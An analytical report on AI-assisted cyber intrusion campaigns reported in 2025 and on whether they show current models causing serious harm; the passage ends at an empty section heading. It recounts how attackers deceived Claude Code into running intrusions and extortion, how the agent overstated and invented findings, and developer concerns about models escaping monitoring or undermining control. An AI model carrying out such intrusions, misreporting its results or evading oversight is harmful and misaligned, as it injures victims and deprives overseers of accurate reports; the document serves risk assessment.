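# AI-assisted cyber intrusion campaigns reported in 2025, and whether they show that current models do serious harm

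## How a computer intrusion works and what would count as harm from AI

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network, usually to steal data, extort money or spy. Attackers have always used software, and some now also use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models' role grew in 2025. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, reported in August that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for much of the work of breaking into organisations. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had done the same, in a campaign it labels GTG-1002. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a trade-press account of the November campaign, reports that the group automated 80–90% of the work and targeted about 30 organisations.

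Reports that AI agents did most of the work in real break-ins raise the question of whether today's models are already dangerous. Many safety researchers had thought that the models of the day were not. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) makes the limited claim that models had become "genuinely useful" for both attack and defence, and that their cyber capabilities had doubled in six months in tests. A model can be useful to attackers without causing any additional break-ins. The share of the work it does is also a poor measure of harm. If an attacker automates nine-tenths of a break-in that he would have finished anyway, he saves labour, but the victim is no worse off. But a model that supplies one skill the attacker lacks may determine whether the break-in happens at all.

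### The stages of an intrusion

NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that predates attackers' use of language models, divides an attack into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and "affect", in which the attacker carries out their goal. The standard catalogue, ATT&CK, is more detailed. It is maintained by the American non-profit MITRE and sorts attackers' behaviour into "tactics", each of them an aim such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the tactic of evading defences was split into two in April 2026, which raised the total from 14 to 15, so older sources list 14. Six stages are enough for judging what AI adds.

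The first stage is reconnaissance. The attacker reads staff profiles on social media, looks for technical details that employees have accidentally revealed on support forums, and scans the target's network to learn what software runs there. Much of this is tedious, but it takes skill to recognize which of many small findings offers a way in. The NCSC estimated that preparing a targeted attack could take months.

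Next, the attacker gains initial access, either through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration, or through a person who gives away a password or opens a malicious attachment. Code that uses a vulnerability is called an exploit. A vulnerability for which the maker has no fix yet is called a zero-day, and according to the NCSC, one could sell for hundreds of thousands of pounds in 2016. Most attackers didn't need a zero-day. They began with off-the-shelf tools and publicly known flaws, and their main decision was which route to take.

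Once inside, the attacker steals credentials: account names, passwords and the digital tokens that keep a user logged in. An administrator's account is the most useful because it gives access to other machines and lets the attacker pass for a legitimate user. The attacker then uses the credentials to move from the first machine to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. A human operator doing this has to understand an unfamiliar network, find the valuable systems and avoid setting off the monitoring. This is slow and hard to plan because the operator learns something new from each machine.

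Exfiltration is the copying of data out of the network. Someone must decide what to take, and often has to sort through many files to find it. The next step depends on the attacker's motive. Criminals extort the victim by encrypting its systems, threatening to publish the stolen data, or both, then name a price and negotiate. Spies read what they have taken and try to stay unnoticed. Some attackers leave a hidden way back in, for themselves or for a buyer.

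The order is loose and attackers repeat stages, but a failure at any necessary one can end the attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their risk models on this. They multiply the chances of getting through each step, given success at the step before:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Small improvements at each step therefore compound. In a hypothetical attack with six steps that must all succeed, an 80% chance at each step gives the whole attack about a 26% chance, while 90% at each step gives it about 53%. If one step has only a 5% chance, the whole attack has at most a 5% chance, however good the AI is at the other five. This calculation is a simplification because it ignores partial success, but it shows why it matters so much which stages AI can take over.

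### Coding agents and attack frameworks

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code and uses tools over many steps with little human input. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, repeating this until it finishes the task or gets stuck. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an agent told to fix a bug in a login system. The agent searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits several, and runs tests to check the fix. It can also connect to outside services and delegate parts of the job to other agents. An intruder can use the same loop, because exploring an unfamiliar network also involves running commands, reading the output and trying again.

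The developer sets the objective and the loop runs independently, but by default Claude Code asks the user's permission before it changes files or runs commands, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code*. This protects users from the agent's mistakes but does not protect a third party whom the user means to attack. Anthropic has other measures against such attacks, including automated detection and account bans.

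An attack framework is the software around a model that splits an operation into tasks, passes them to agents and keeps track of the results. An intrusion campaign is a connected series of break-ins or attempted break-ins by one actor against several organisations. It lasts much longer than one session with a model, so the work has to be coordinated across sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation in which a lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. The framework saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could resume where the last one stopped.

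Agents can in principle contribute at every stage, but attackers have used them more at some stages than at others. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic used ATT&CK categories to sort the activity of 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and 84% had used it to evade defences in some way. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement. It seems that most of these people used AI to prepare an attack, and either did the work inside the network themselves or never got that far. The team chose accounts whose activity it could describe in detail, so they are not a random sample, and it counted what people used Claude for, not whether they succeeded.

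The 54 accounts with lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 on Anthropic's own scale of 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. In most of the operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, automation went further. Agents carried out reconnaissance, exploitation and exfiltration directly, while people set the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic says it chose these cases as the most notable it had found, so they show how far automation can go but provide very little evidence of how often that happens.

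A count of techniques doesn't show this difference. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used a similar number. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's top score to the way its framework chained the stages together. ATT&CK had no entry for such orchestration when they wrote. The October release added techniques that involve AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month.

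### Uplift and the counterfactual

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so an investigator can read every exchange between an attacker and a model and still not know whether the attacker would otherwise have hired a helper, used older tools, taken a month longer or given up.

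Anthropic defines uplift as both the boost to an attacker's capability and the extra harm, but a boost in capability need not lead to extra harm. An attacker who works twice as fast does more harm if he uses the time saved to attack others, but not if he just finishes early. The company looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth, but gives no measure for any of them. Speed is presumably how fast the attacker gets from one stage to the next, scale is how many targets he can work on, and depth is how far he gets into each one and how much he can do there.

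To get from capability to harm one has to count:

added harm = (attempts × success rate × damage per success, with AI) − (attempts × success rate × damage per success, without AI)

The numbers in this example are invented. Without AI, a criminal group attempts 5 intrusions a year, succeeds in 20% of them, and does $1 million of damage each time it succeeds. The expected damage is 5 × 0.20 × $1 million, or $1 million a year. With a coding agent that makes mistakes, the group makes 30 attempts and succeeds in 10% of them. The expected damage is now 30 × 0.10 × $1 million, or $3 million a year, which is $2 million more than before even though each attempt is less likely to succeed. If the group made only 8 attempts at the same 10% success rate, the expected damage would be $0.8 million, less than without AI. A report that an AI agent makes mistakes and fails against most of its targets is therefore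 compatible with either more or less harm overall.

Murray and colleagues use the same product, but with the number of attackers as a separate factor. They call the ratio of attempts with AI to attempts without it, counting all attackers together, "volume uplift", and the ratio of success rates "efficacy uplift". In the example these are 6 and 0.5. A third kind, "target uplift", occurs when attackers move up to larger and better-defended victims, which raises the damage per success.

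They applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to espionage by the most capable states. The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine. Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the estimators thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and partly because of a quirk in how they stated their uncertainty. No single factor drove the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because attackers risk being caught, so they may not want to make six times as many attempts, as in the example above, even when they can.

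These results are weak evidence about the size of the uplift, and Murray and colleagues call them illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. A language model stood in for experts in the rest. Where the two could be compared, the humans expected far more uplift, in some cases more than ten times as much. The risk models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, with no safeguards. The baseline is uncertain too, because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet.

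### Modest uplift, serious harm, catastrophic harm

Modest uplift means that AI saves attackers time or lets them reach somewhat more victims, but the added damage is small compared with that of a major attack. Serious harm means damage comparable to that of a major conventional cyberattack: mass data theft, large-scale extortion, or an outage of an essential service such as a hospital network or a water supply. Catastrophic harm means mass deaths or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

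A campaign can do serious harm even when AI gives the attackers very little extra capability. For example, if a capable state group uses an AI agent to steal millions of records that it would have stolen anyway, the theft is serious but AI has added little to the harm. Assessing harm from AI in any campaign therefore requires judging both how bad the damage was and how much of it would have happened without AI, because only the additional damage counts.

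Harm in the top grade could also come from many small incidents. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage without any single catastrophe. If the yearly figure were $500 billion, AI that made cybercrime 40% more damaging overall would add $200 billion, spread over a very large number of ordinary frauds and extortions, none of which would look catastrophic. People who ask whether a model could cause a catastrophe usually have one great event in mind, and a search for such an event would miss this kind of harm.

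Money is also an imperfect measure of harm. Murray and colleagues convert everything into dollars for simplicity, but acknowledge that attacks can cause psychological and physical harm and, when they hit critical infrastructure, deaths. Espionage fits the formula worst because nobody knows the dollar value of a stolen diplomatic archive. AI developers have set their own formal thresholds, mostly based on what a model can do. Murray and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who the attacker and victim are and how well the victim defends itself.

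### Misuse and unprompted action

In all the cases so far, a person intended the break-in and used a model as a tool, which is misuse. A model could also do harm unprompted by breaking into a system that nobody asked it to enter, either while pursuing some task or for reasons its developers did not foresee.

The border is somewhat blurred. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally ends up with an exploit that can spread by itself. The user prompted the agent, but nobody intended to make a weapon. Or a company might authorise an agent to break into the company's own network to test its defences, and the agent might continue into a supplier's network without authorisation.

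The distinction between misuse and unprompted action matters because people who judge present models harmless often mean that the models do not cause catastrophic harm of either kind, and also that they could not. Evidence from intrusion campaigns bears directly on misuse. It is also relevant to whether models could cause harm unprompted, since a model that can find its way through a bank's network for a criminal has the skill to do so without him. But a criminal's logs contain almost no evidence about whether a model would break into a network when nobody had asked it to.

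## Until mid-2025: why the models of the time were judged not dangerous

Before the summer of 2025, much of what the public knew about attackers' use of language models came from threat reports, in which companies publish their findings from investigating misuse or attacks. AI developers also tested their models and wrote safety policies defining what a dangerous model could do. The developers concluded from this material that models helped attackers work faster but had not given them important new abilities.

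### The first threat reports

Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published two early threat reports together on 14 February 2024. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 attackers, including 160 state actors, through the servers and online identities they used. It passed its observations to OpenAI so that OpenAI could look for misuse on its own platform. Because the search started from known attackers, it was unlikely to find a newcomer who had learned to hack with a model's help.

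The companies named five hacking groups that investigators tie to governments. Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, asked about satellite communications and radar, and wanted help with basic scripts. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked for experts on North Korea and drafted messages probably meant to deceive them. An Iranian group, Crimson Sandstorm, generated phishing emails and asked how to avoid detection on a machine it had already entered. Of the two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon used the models for scripts, translation and commands that an intruder would run once inside a network. Salmon Typhoon used them much like a search engine, to look up intelligence agencies and prominent people. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

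Microsoft concluded that the attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool on the offensive landscape". It had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) claimed that the models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". Chat logs alone can't establish this, but OpenAI also cited earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts, who had found that it added little to what attackers could already do with public non-AI tools.

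In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group published a larger study, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. Google's analysts, with help from a language model, reviewed the prompts that known state-linked groups had typed into the web version of Gemini, the company's chat assistant. The groups came from more than 20 countries. Iranian groups used Gemini most, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian use. APT42 worked mainly on phishing and on vulnerabilities that were already public. North Korean groups drafted cover letters and researched jobs, probably to help place undercover IT workers in Western companies. Chinese groups asked how to get deeper into networks, and Google compared their requests to those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine tasks.

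Google concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". Attackers had become more productive, but Google saw no sign that they were developing novel capabilities. For skilled attackers, it compared the models to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that both security testers and criminals use. Less skilled attackers could also learn from the models and build tools more quickly.

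The reports give decent evidence of how known groups used chat assistants, but much weaker evidence of how much harm AI could do. Each company could see only how people used the services it ran or monitored, so its data would miss an attacker using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The investigators also mostly counted requests, so they could rarely tell whether the answers had helped anyone break in.

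Two further gaps matter more for what came later. First, Google's data contained very little evidence about agents. Google distinguished between attackers who ask a model for help with their own campaigns and those who instruct a model or agent to carry out the malicious action itself, and the overwhelming majority of what it saw was requests for help. Second, the added harm from higher productivity isn't necessarily small. Google wrote that AI let attackers work faster and at higher volume, and a group that makes more attempts can do more damage even if it has learned nothing new.

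OpenAI was still using the same language in October 2025, when Michael Flossman, who led its threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the cases it had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. By November, Google (2025) reported that attackers had moved on from productivity gains to using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations.

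### Google DeepMind's search for savings in an attacker's costs

In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed measuring something closer to harm. Their paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argues that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attacks. Some stages take experts months, and that expense has limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. If a model can do such a stage cheaply, more people can afford the attack. The team compared its method to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks instead of groceries.

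To select types of attack, the team analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches. It chose seven, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. Some of this material was the Gemini data behind Google's January report, so the two studies are not independent.

The team next looked for bottlenecks, which it defined as stages that made up at least 10% of the total cost. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, if a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI. The team then converted days of work into dollars, using a salary of $500,000.

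The most expensive stage was weaponization, in which the attacker builds the malware or exploit. It took about 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. Reconnaissance came second with 19%. Some of the averages depend heavily on a single attack. Where the attacker's actions after reaching his goal were a bottleneck, they cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 if SolarWinds is excluded. The choice of a Google specialist also limits the survey, because such a person already has most of the skills. The estimates are therefore about saved labour and give little evidence on whether AI would let a beginner attempt the attack at all.

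The team then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's line of smaller, faster models, on 50 capture-the-flag challenges. Each challenge requires breaking into a small practice system and finding a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Pattern Labs, had kept the challenges private, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

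The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones, and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (which includes avoiding detection), 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information, and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It made simple syntax errors, invented command options, fell back on generic strategies, and sometimes got stuck trying small variations of a failed idea. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at avoiding detection because those challenges needed fewer long sequences of exactly correct commands.

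The team judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks. The test supports that judgment fairly well for this model, but it is much weaker evidence about the best models of early 2025, or about an agent with time to run several hundred commands. The results are also solve rates, so they don't measure how much money AI saves attackers, which is central to the team's argument. The team outlined which stages of an attack might become cheaper but gave no dollar figure for the savings.

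The relatively high score for avoiding detection was a warning that testing only exploitation would miss part of the risk. Most of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues later examined had used Claude to avoid detection.

### Thresholds in the developers' safety policies

The developers had to decide in advance what result would count as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is roughly what this report calls catastrophic harm, and far more damage than an ordinary large data theft causes. OpenAI set two cyber thresholds at capabilities it thought would raise the risk of such harm, rather than at the harm itself.

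A model reaches the **High** level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do so in either of two ways:

- it automates whole operations, from start to finish, against reasonably well-defended targets
- it automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

The **Critical** level also has two alternatives:

- with tools but without human intervention, the model finds and builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems
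- given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out novel attack strategies against well-defended targets from start to finish.

OpenAI would not release a High model until it had safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it would halt further development until it had determined which safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI also required that a risk meet two conditions before the company tracks it this closely. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The second condition fits a sudden blackout better than a slow rise in fraud, even if the fraud ends up costing more. Yet the concern behind the High level is partly a larger volume of ordinary attacks, so the framework treats the two kinds of harm inconsistently.

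Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. Two of these levels concern cyberattacks. A model reaches "cyber autonomy level 1" if it can drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, for instance by automating them fully. It reaches "cyber uplift level 1" if it can cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks, such as those on well-defended organisations or national infrastructure, by a factor of ten or more compared with using the AI and tools of 2024.

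Based on the averages in the DeepMind survey, an attack would still cost about 64% of what it did before if AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else. If AI also made reconnaissance and the final stage free, about 27% would remain, which is less than a fourfold saving. These figures are rough, since the survey's baseline is an attacker with no AI at all and its averages are uncertain. But they suggest that a model would have to help with nearly every stage to reach the threshold of a tenfold reduction, and that a test of one skill could not show whether it had.

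Google planned to set lower "alert thresholds" in its tests so that it would have warning before a model reached a critical level. It recommended only moderate protection against theft for models at either cyber level, partly because defenders might benefit from the same capabilities. It acknowledged that nobody knew how closely the levels would correspond to real harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version effective 14 May, set no threshold for cyber capabilities. Its thresholds covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the automation of AI research. It listed "Cyber Operations" separately, as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. This category included the discovery of new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware, and extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic committed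 to consulting experts and to testing for these abilities either before or after release. It said it had not set a threshold because the right level was unclear and because the same abilities might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model could become much better at intrusions without triggering any automatic change in safeguards, though Anthropic could still ban the people who misused it. In 2026, models began to cross other developers' cyber thresholds.

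### The argument for present harmlessness

In mid-2025 a person could believe that AI might one day cause a catastrophe and also that the models then in use could not. Many safety researchers did. The developers' own documents contain the main parts of the argument, though these are company positions, and individual researchers may have had other reasons. It has four premises:

1. Agents are unreliable. They make too many mistakes to carry out a long and difficult attack.
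2. Uplift is small. An attacker can do little with a model that he could not do without it.
3. Misuse is caught. Models refuse dangerous requests, and developers find and ban many of the attackers who try.
4. The great risk comes with later systems, whose abilities approach those of skilled people and which may pursue aims of their own.

This report uses "present harmlessness" for the conclusion that the models in use do not and could not cause catastrophic harm. The conclusion would still hold if they caused a great deal of lesser harm.

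The unreliability of agents was the best-measured premise, thanks to tests like the one by Rodriguez and colleagues. It applies both to misuse and to harm that a model might do unprompted, since an agent that gets lost halfway through an intrusion fails no matter who set the goal. Errors compound over single commands just as they do over the stages of an attack. If an agent must issue 30 commands in a row and gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the sequence without error only about 21% of the time. At 99% accuracy per command, that rises to 74%. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make an agent succeed at tasks it used to fail most of the time. Real agents can also notice an error and try again, so their success rates may be higher.

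The premise is weaker when a person works with the agent. An experienced attacker can correct its mistakes, choose the targets and take over when it gets stuck. An agent that fails most of its tests may still save such an attacker weeks of work. The claim that uplift is small, which concerns only misuse, therefore needs its own evidence. In 2025 that evidence came largely from the threat reports and from comparisons with existing tools. The reports covered people who already worked for capable hacking groups, and beginners quite possibly gained more.

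It is harder to judge how much misuse developers catch, because they can count only what they detect. Google reported only a handful of attempts to get round Gemini's rules by copying publicly available prompts, and all of them failed. In one case the attackers gave up after a refusal. Microsoft and OpenAI closed the accounts they had linked to misuse, but OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it would not be able to stop every instance. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the safeguards standard for High models "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

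Detection also supports only half of the conclusion. Safeguards may explain why a model does not cause a catastrophe, but a model that needs them could cause one without them. In its April 2025 assessment, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This is a stronger claim than that the safeguards work, and it rests entirely on what the models could do in tests.

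AI developers have described severe risks as lying in the future since at least May 2024, when Google DeepMind (2024) called the risks in its first safety framework "beyond the reach of present-day models". Eleven months later, OpenAI judged its current models harmless but expected a shorter wait. It wrote that systems would "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and gave this as a reason for preparing safeguards.

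This premise applies to misuse of stronger models, and most of the argument about a model's own aims also depends on it. Anthropic's main requirement on misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what people want from the model, would take effect once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to explain which risks such goals posed and how it had reduced them. OpenAI would require safeguards against misalignment once a model reached High or Critical capability in any tracked area. It worried, among other things, that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction might break out of the technical restrictions OpenAI used to monitor it.

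Google used the term "deceptive alignment" for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. A model would reach Google's first threshold if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that nobody could rule out its significantly undermining human control. Google explicitly took no position on how likely this was. The developers thus argued that the models of the time were safe in this respect mostly because they were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, whatever their aims.

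The argument would therefore weaken on both sides if agents became reliable enough to carry a break-in from one stage to the next. Attackers would have more to gain from them, and developers could no longer rely on incompetence to limit what a model did unprompted. But one successful intrusion would not be nearly enough to refute the claim that current models are harmless. A criminal could use a model to extort a dozen companies and do serious harm while causing far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI's definition requires.

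## Summer and autumn 2025: two campaigns run through a coding agent

In August and November 2025, Anthropic published accounts of two intrusion campaigns in which Claude Code ran commands inside the victims' networks. Earlier threat reports had mostly described people who asked a chat assistant for help and then did the work themselves. Almost everything publicly known about the two campaigns comes from Anthropic, which could read the attackers' exchanges with Claude but named none of the victims.

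### GTG-2002: one criminal and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal the company labels GTG-2002. The criminal stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid, but did not encrypt their systems as ransomware gangs do. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. It is unclear how many of them the criminal broke into. Anthropic wrote in the full report that the operation "potentially" affected all 17, but in a shorter summary only that the criminal had targeted them.

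The criminal used Claude Code at every stage. It scanned thousands of VPN gateways, which employees use to log in to an organisation's network from outside, and sorted the possible ways in by country and technology. During live break-ins it identified the most important servers, extracted login details and advised the criminal on reaching further machines. When its first attempts to hide the criminal's tools from security software failed, it came up with other methods. It then copied and organised the stolen data, which included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled documents. The victims included a defence contractor and a financial institution.

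Claude Code also did much of the extortion work. It analysed each victim's finances to suggest a ransom, and it wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's figures and made threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. It drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing people named in it. Most of this is ordinary office work that a test of hacking skill would not measure, but it probably affects how much a criminal makes from each break-in.

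Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. If all 17 organisations had received and paid a demand in that range, the total would have been between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid. Ransoms would be only part of the harm, since patients and employees may suffer from the theft of their records even if no one pays. Anthropic puts the number of individual records only in the thousands.

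The criminal set the aim and gave Claude Code standing instructions on preferred methods and which targets to prioritize. Anthropic says these were only a guide and that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word a demand. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as OODA Loop reported.

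Three months later, Anthropic's description of the same case sounded less autonomous. It wrote in November that the actor had started from VPN access that was already compromised, and that humans had remained "very much in the loop". Both accounts can be true, because an agent can do work at every stage while a person directs it. But Anthropic called GTG-2002's use of AI unprecedented when the case was new, and stressed the human's part once there was a more autonomous case for comparison. Descriptions like "end-to-end" are therefore a poor guide to how much autonomy increased between the two campaigns.

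Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. The case is decent evidence that AI increased the scale of the attacks, since 17 targets in a month is a lot for one person who also has to read the stolen files and write the demands. It is much weaker evidence that AI turns beginners into capable intruders. Anthropic calls this criminal sophisticated, and the standing instructions covered a wide range of attack methods, so the person was probably already skilled. Other cases in the August report better support the company's claim that people with few technical skills can now commit complex crimes, such as that of a ransomware seller who apparently could not have programmed the encryption without Claude.

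Outsiders also can't judge how good Claude's work was, because the ransom notes and profit plans that Anthropic published are simulations its own team wrote after studying the real ones.

### A nine-month campaign against Vietnam

The August report also covers a Chinese actor who used Claude over nine months against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. Claude wrote scanning tools and exploits, analysed the scan results and helped plan movement through networks. Anthropic found that the actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics then in MITRE's catalogue, but described Claude as assisting someone who already had broad technical expertise.

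The actor appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic was cautious about this and, in its shorter summary, called the case an attempt to compromise Vietnamese telecommunications. If the break-ins succeeded, they may well have done more harm than GTG-2002's, though perhaps little of that harm was due to AI.

Anthropic found both this actor and GTG-2002 through ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators search for suspicious activity. It built automated detection for such cases afterwards. Anthropic did catch the misuse, as the argument that current models are harmless assumed it would, but only after one actor had apparently used Claude for nine months and the other had stolen data from several organisations.

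### GTG-1002: about 30 targets and a "handful" of intrusions

In mid-September 2025 one of Anthropic's automated systems flagged activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. The group, GTG-1002, had targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means between three and six, the group got into about 10–20% of its targets. Without a baseline, we can't tell from that figure whether Claude made the group more effective.

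Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from about nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein kept some of the evidence private.

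The group had built an attack framework around Claude Code. Its agents used outside software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. Human operators carried out almost all of the first, choosing targets and launching the framework. They also misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude mapped the systems of several targets in parallel and catalogued hundreds of services with very little guidance. In one successful intrusion, it also mapped the victim's internal network and identified the valuable databases. Klein told CyberScoop that a person reviewed Claude's results before it went on to test for weaknesses.

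In the third phase, Claude looked for a vulnerability, wrote an exploit and tested whether it would work. An operator then read its findings and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. This approval was probably the most consequential in the campaign, because everything before it was preparation. Once the operator approved, Claude used the exploit to enter the network and began to explore it.

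In the fourth phase, Claude collected credentials inside the network, tried them on other systems and worked out which systems each one opened. Anthropic says in its overview that operators authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, but in its account of this phase it says they reviewed the credentials and authorised access only when a system was particularly sensitive. If the second description is right, Claude could move through much of a network without human approval.

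Anthropic saw the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. Against one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted data, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. A human operator reviewed the results and approved the final choice of what to exfiltrate. In Anthropic's worked example, however, Claude had already created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before the operator looked at them. The operator seems to have decided what to keep after much of the damage to the victim had already happened.

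Documentation, the last phase, ran alongside all the others, and Claude did it without human involvement. Its notes let one operator take over from another. Anthropic also found evidence that the group handed its access to victims' systems to other teams for longer operations. Closing the Claude accounts would not have ended that access, so the victims had to end it themselves once Anthropic had notified them.

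It is hard to say how much harm the campaign did. Anthropic says only that the victims included major technology corporations and government agencies, and that Claude extracted a large amount of private data. The theft could have been serious on the scale used here, or fairly minor if the data was of little use. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified about the case on 17 December 2025. In his statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said the company's main lesson was not about what the attack had accomplished, and called the case one data point on a trend.

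### Ordinary tools and false findings

GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of its own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude. Graham told the committee that the campaign had applied existing methods at scale and had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Because of this, some outside researchers doubted that the campaign was important.

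Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion, that the method could spread quickly because it needed so few special tools. This is only partly convincing, because although the tools were free, Klein called the framework the hardest part of the system to build and said it took intensive human work. A group that couldn't build a framework would gain little from the free tools until someone shared or sold one. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, a security policy newsletter, also identifies the framework as the innovation. He thinks the campaign looks more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation, which would explain the ordinary tools.

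Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because people had to check every claimed result. The company gives no error rate, and its wording varies. Graham testified that the models "frequently hallucinated", while Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude "occasionally" did so.

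The errors limited the campaign without stopping it. A wrong password causes a failed login, which may alert the defenders, but the agent can try another. How much such errors matter depends on the attacker. Uren argues that ransomware gangs, and state groups that steal intellectual property from many targets, can tolerate an agent that blunders because they can move on to another victim. An intelligence service that wants to spy on one well-guarded person may get only one chance.

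In a few cases during the GTG-1002 campaign, an agent completed the whole sequence from reconnaissance to data theft. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that agents were too unreliable to complete a long attack. But people checked the agent's work along the way, and Anthropic does not say how well defended the victims were. Even a valuable target such as a government agency can have poor security.

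### Detection, the ten-day investigation and a correction

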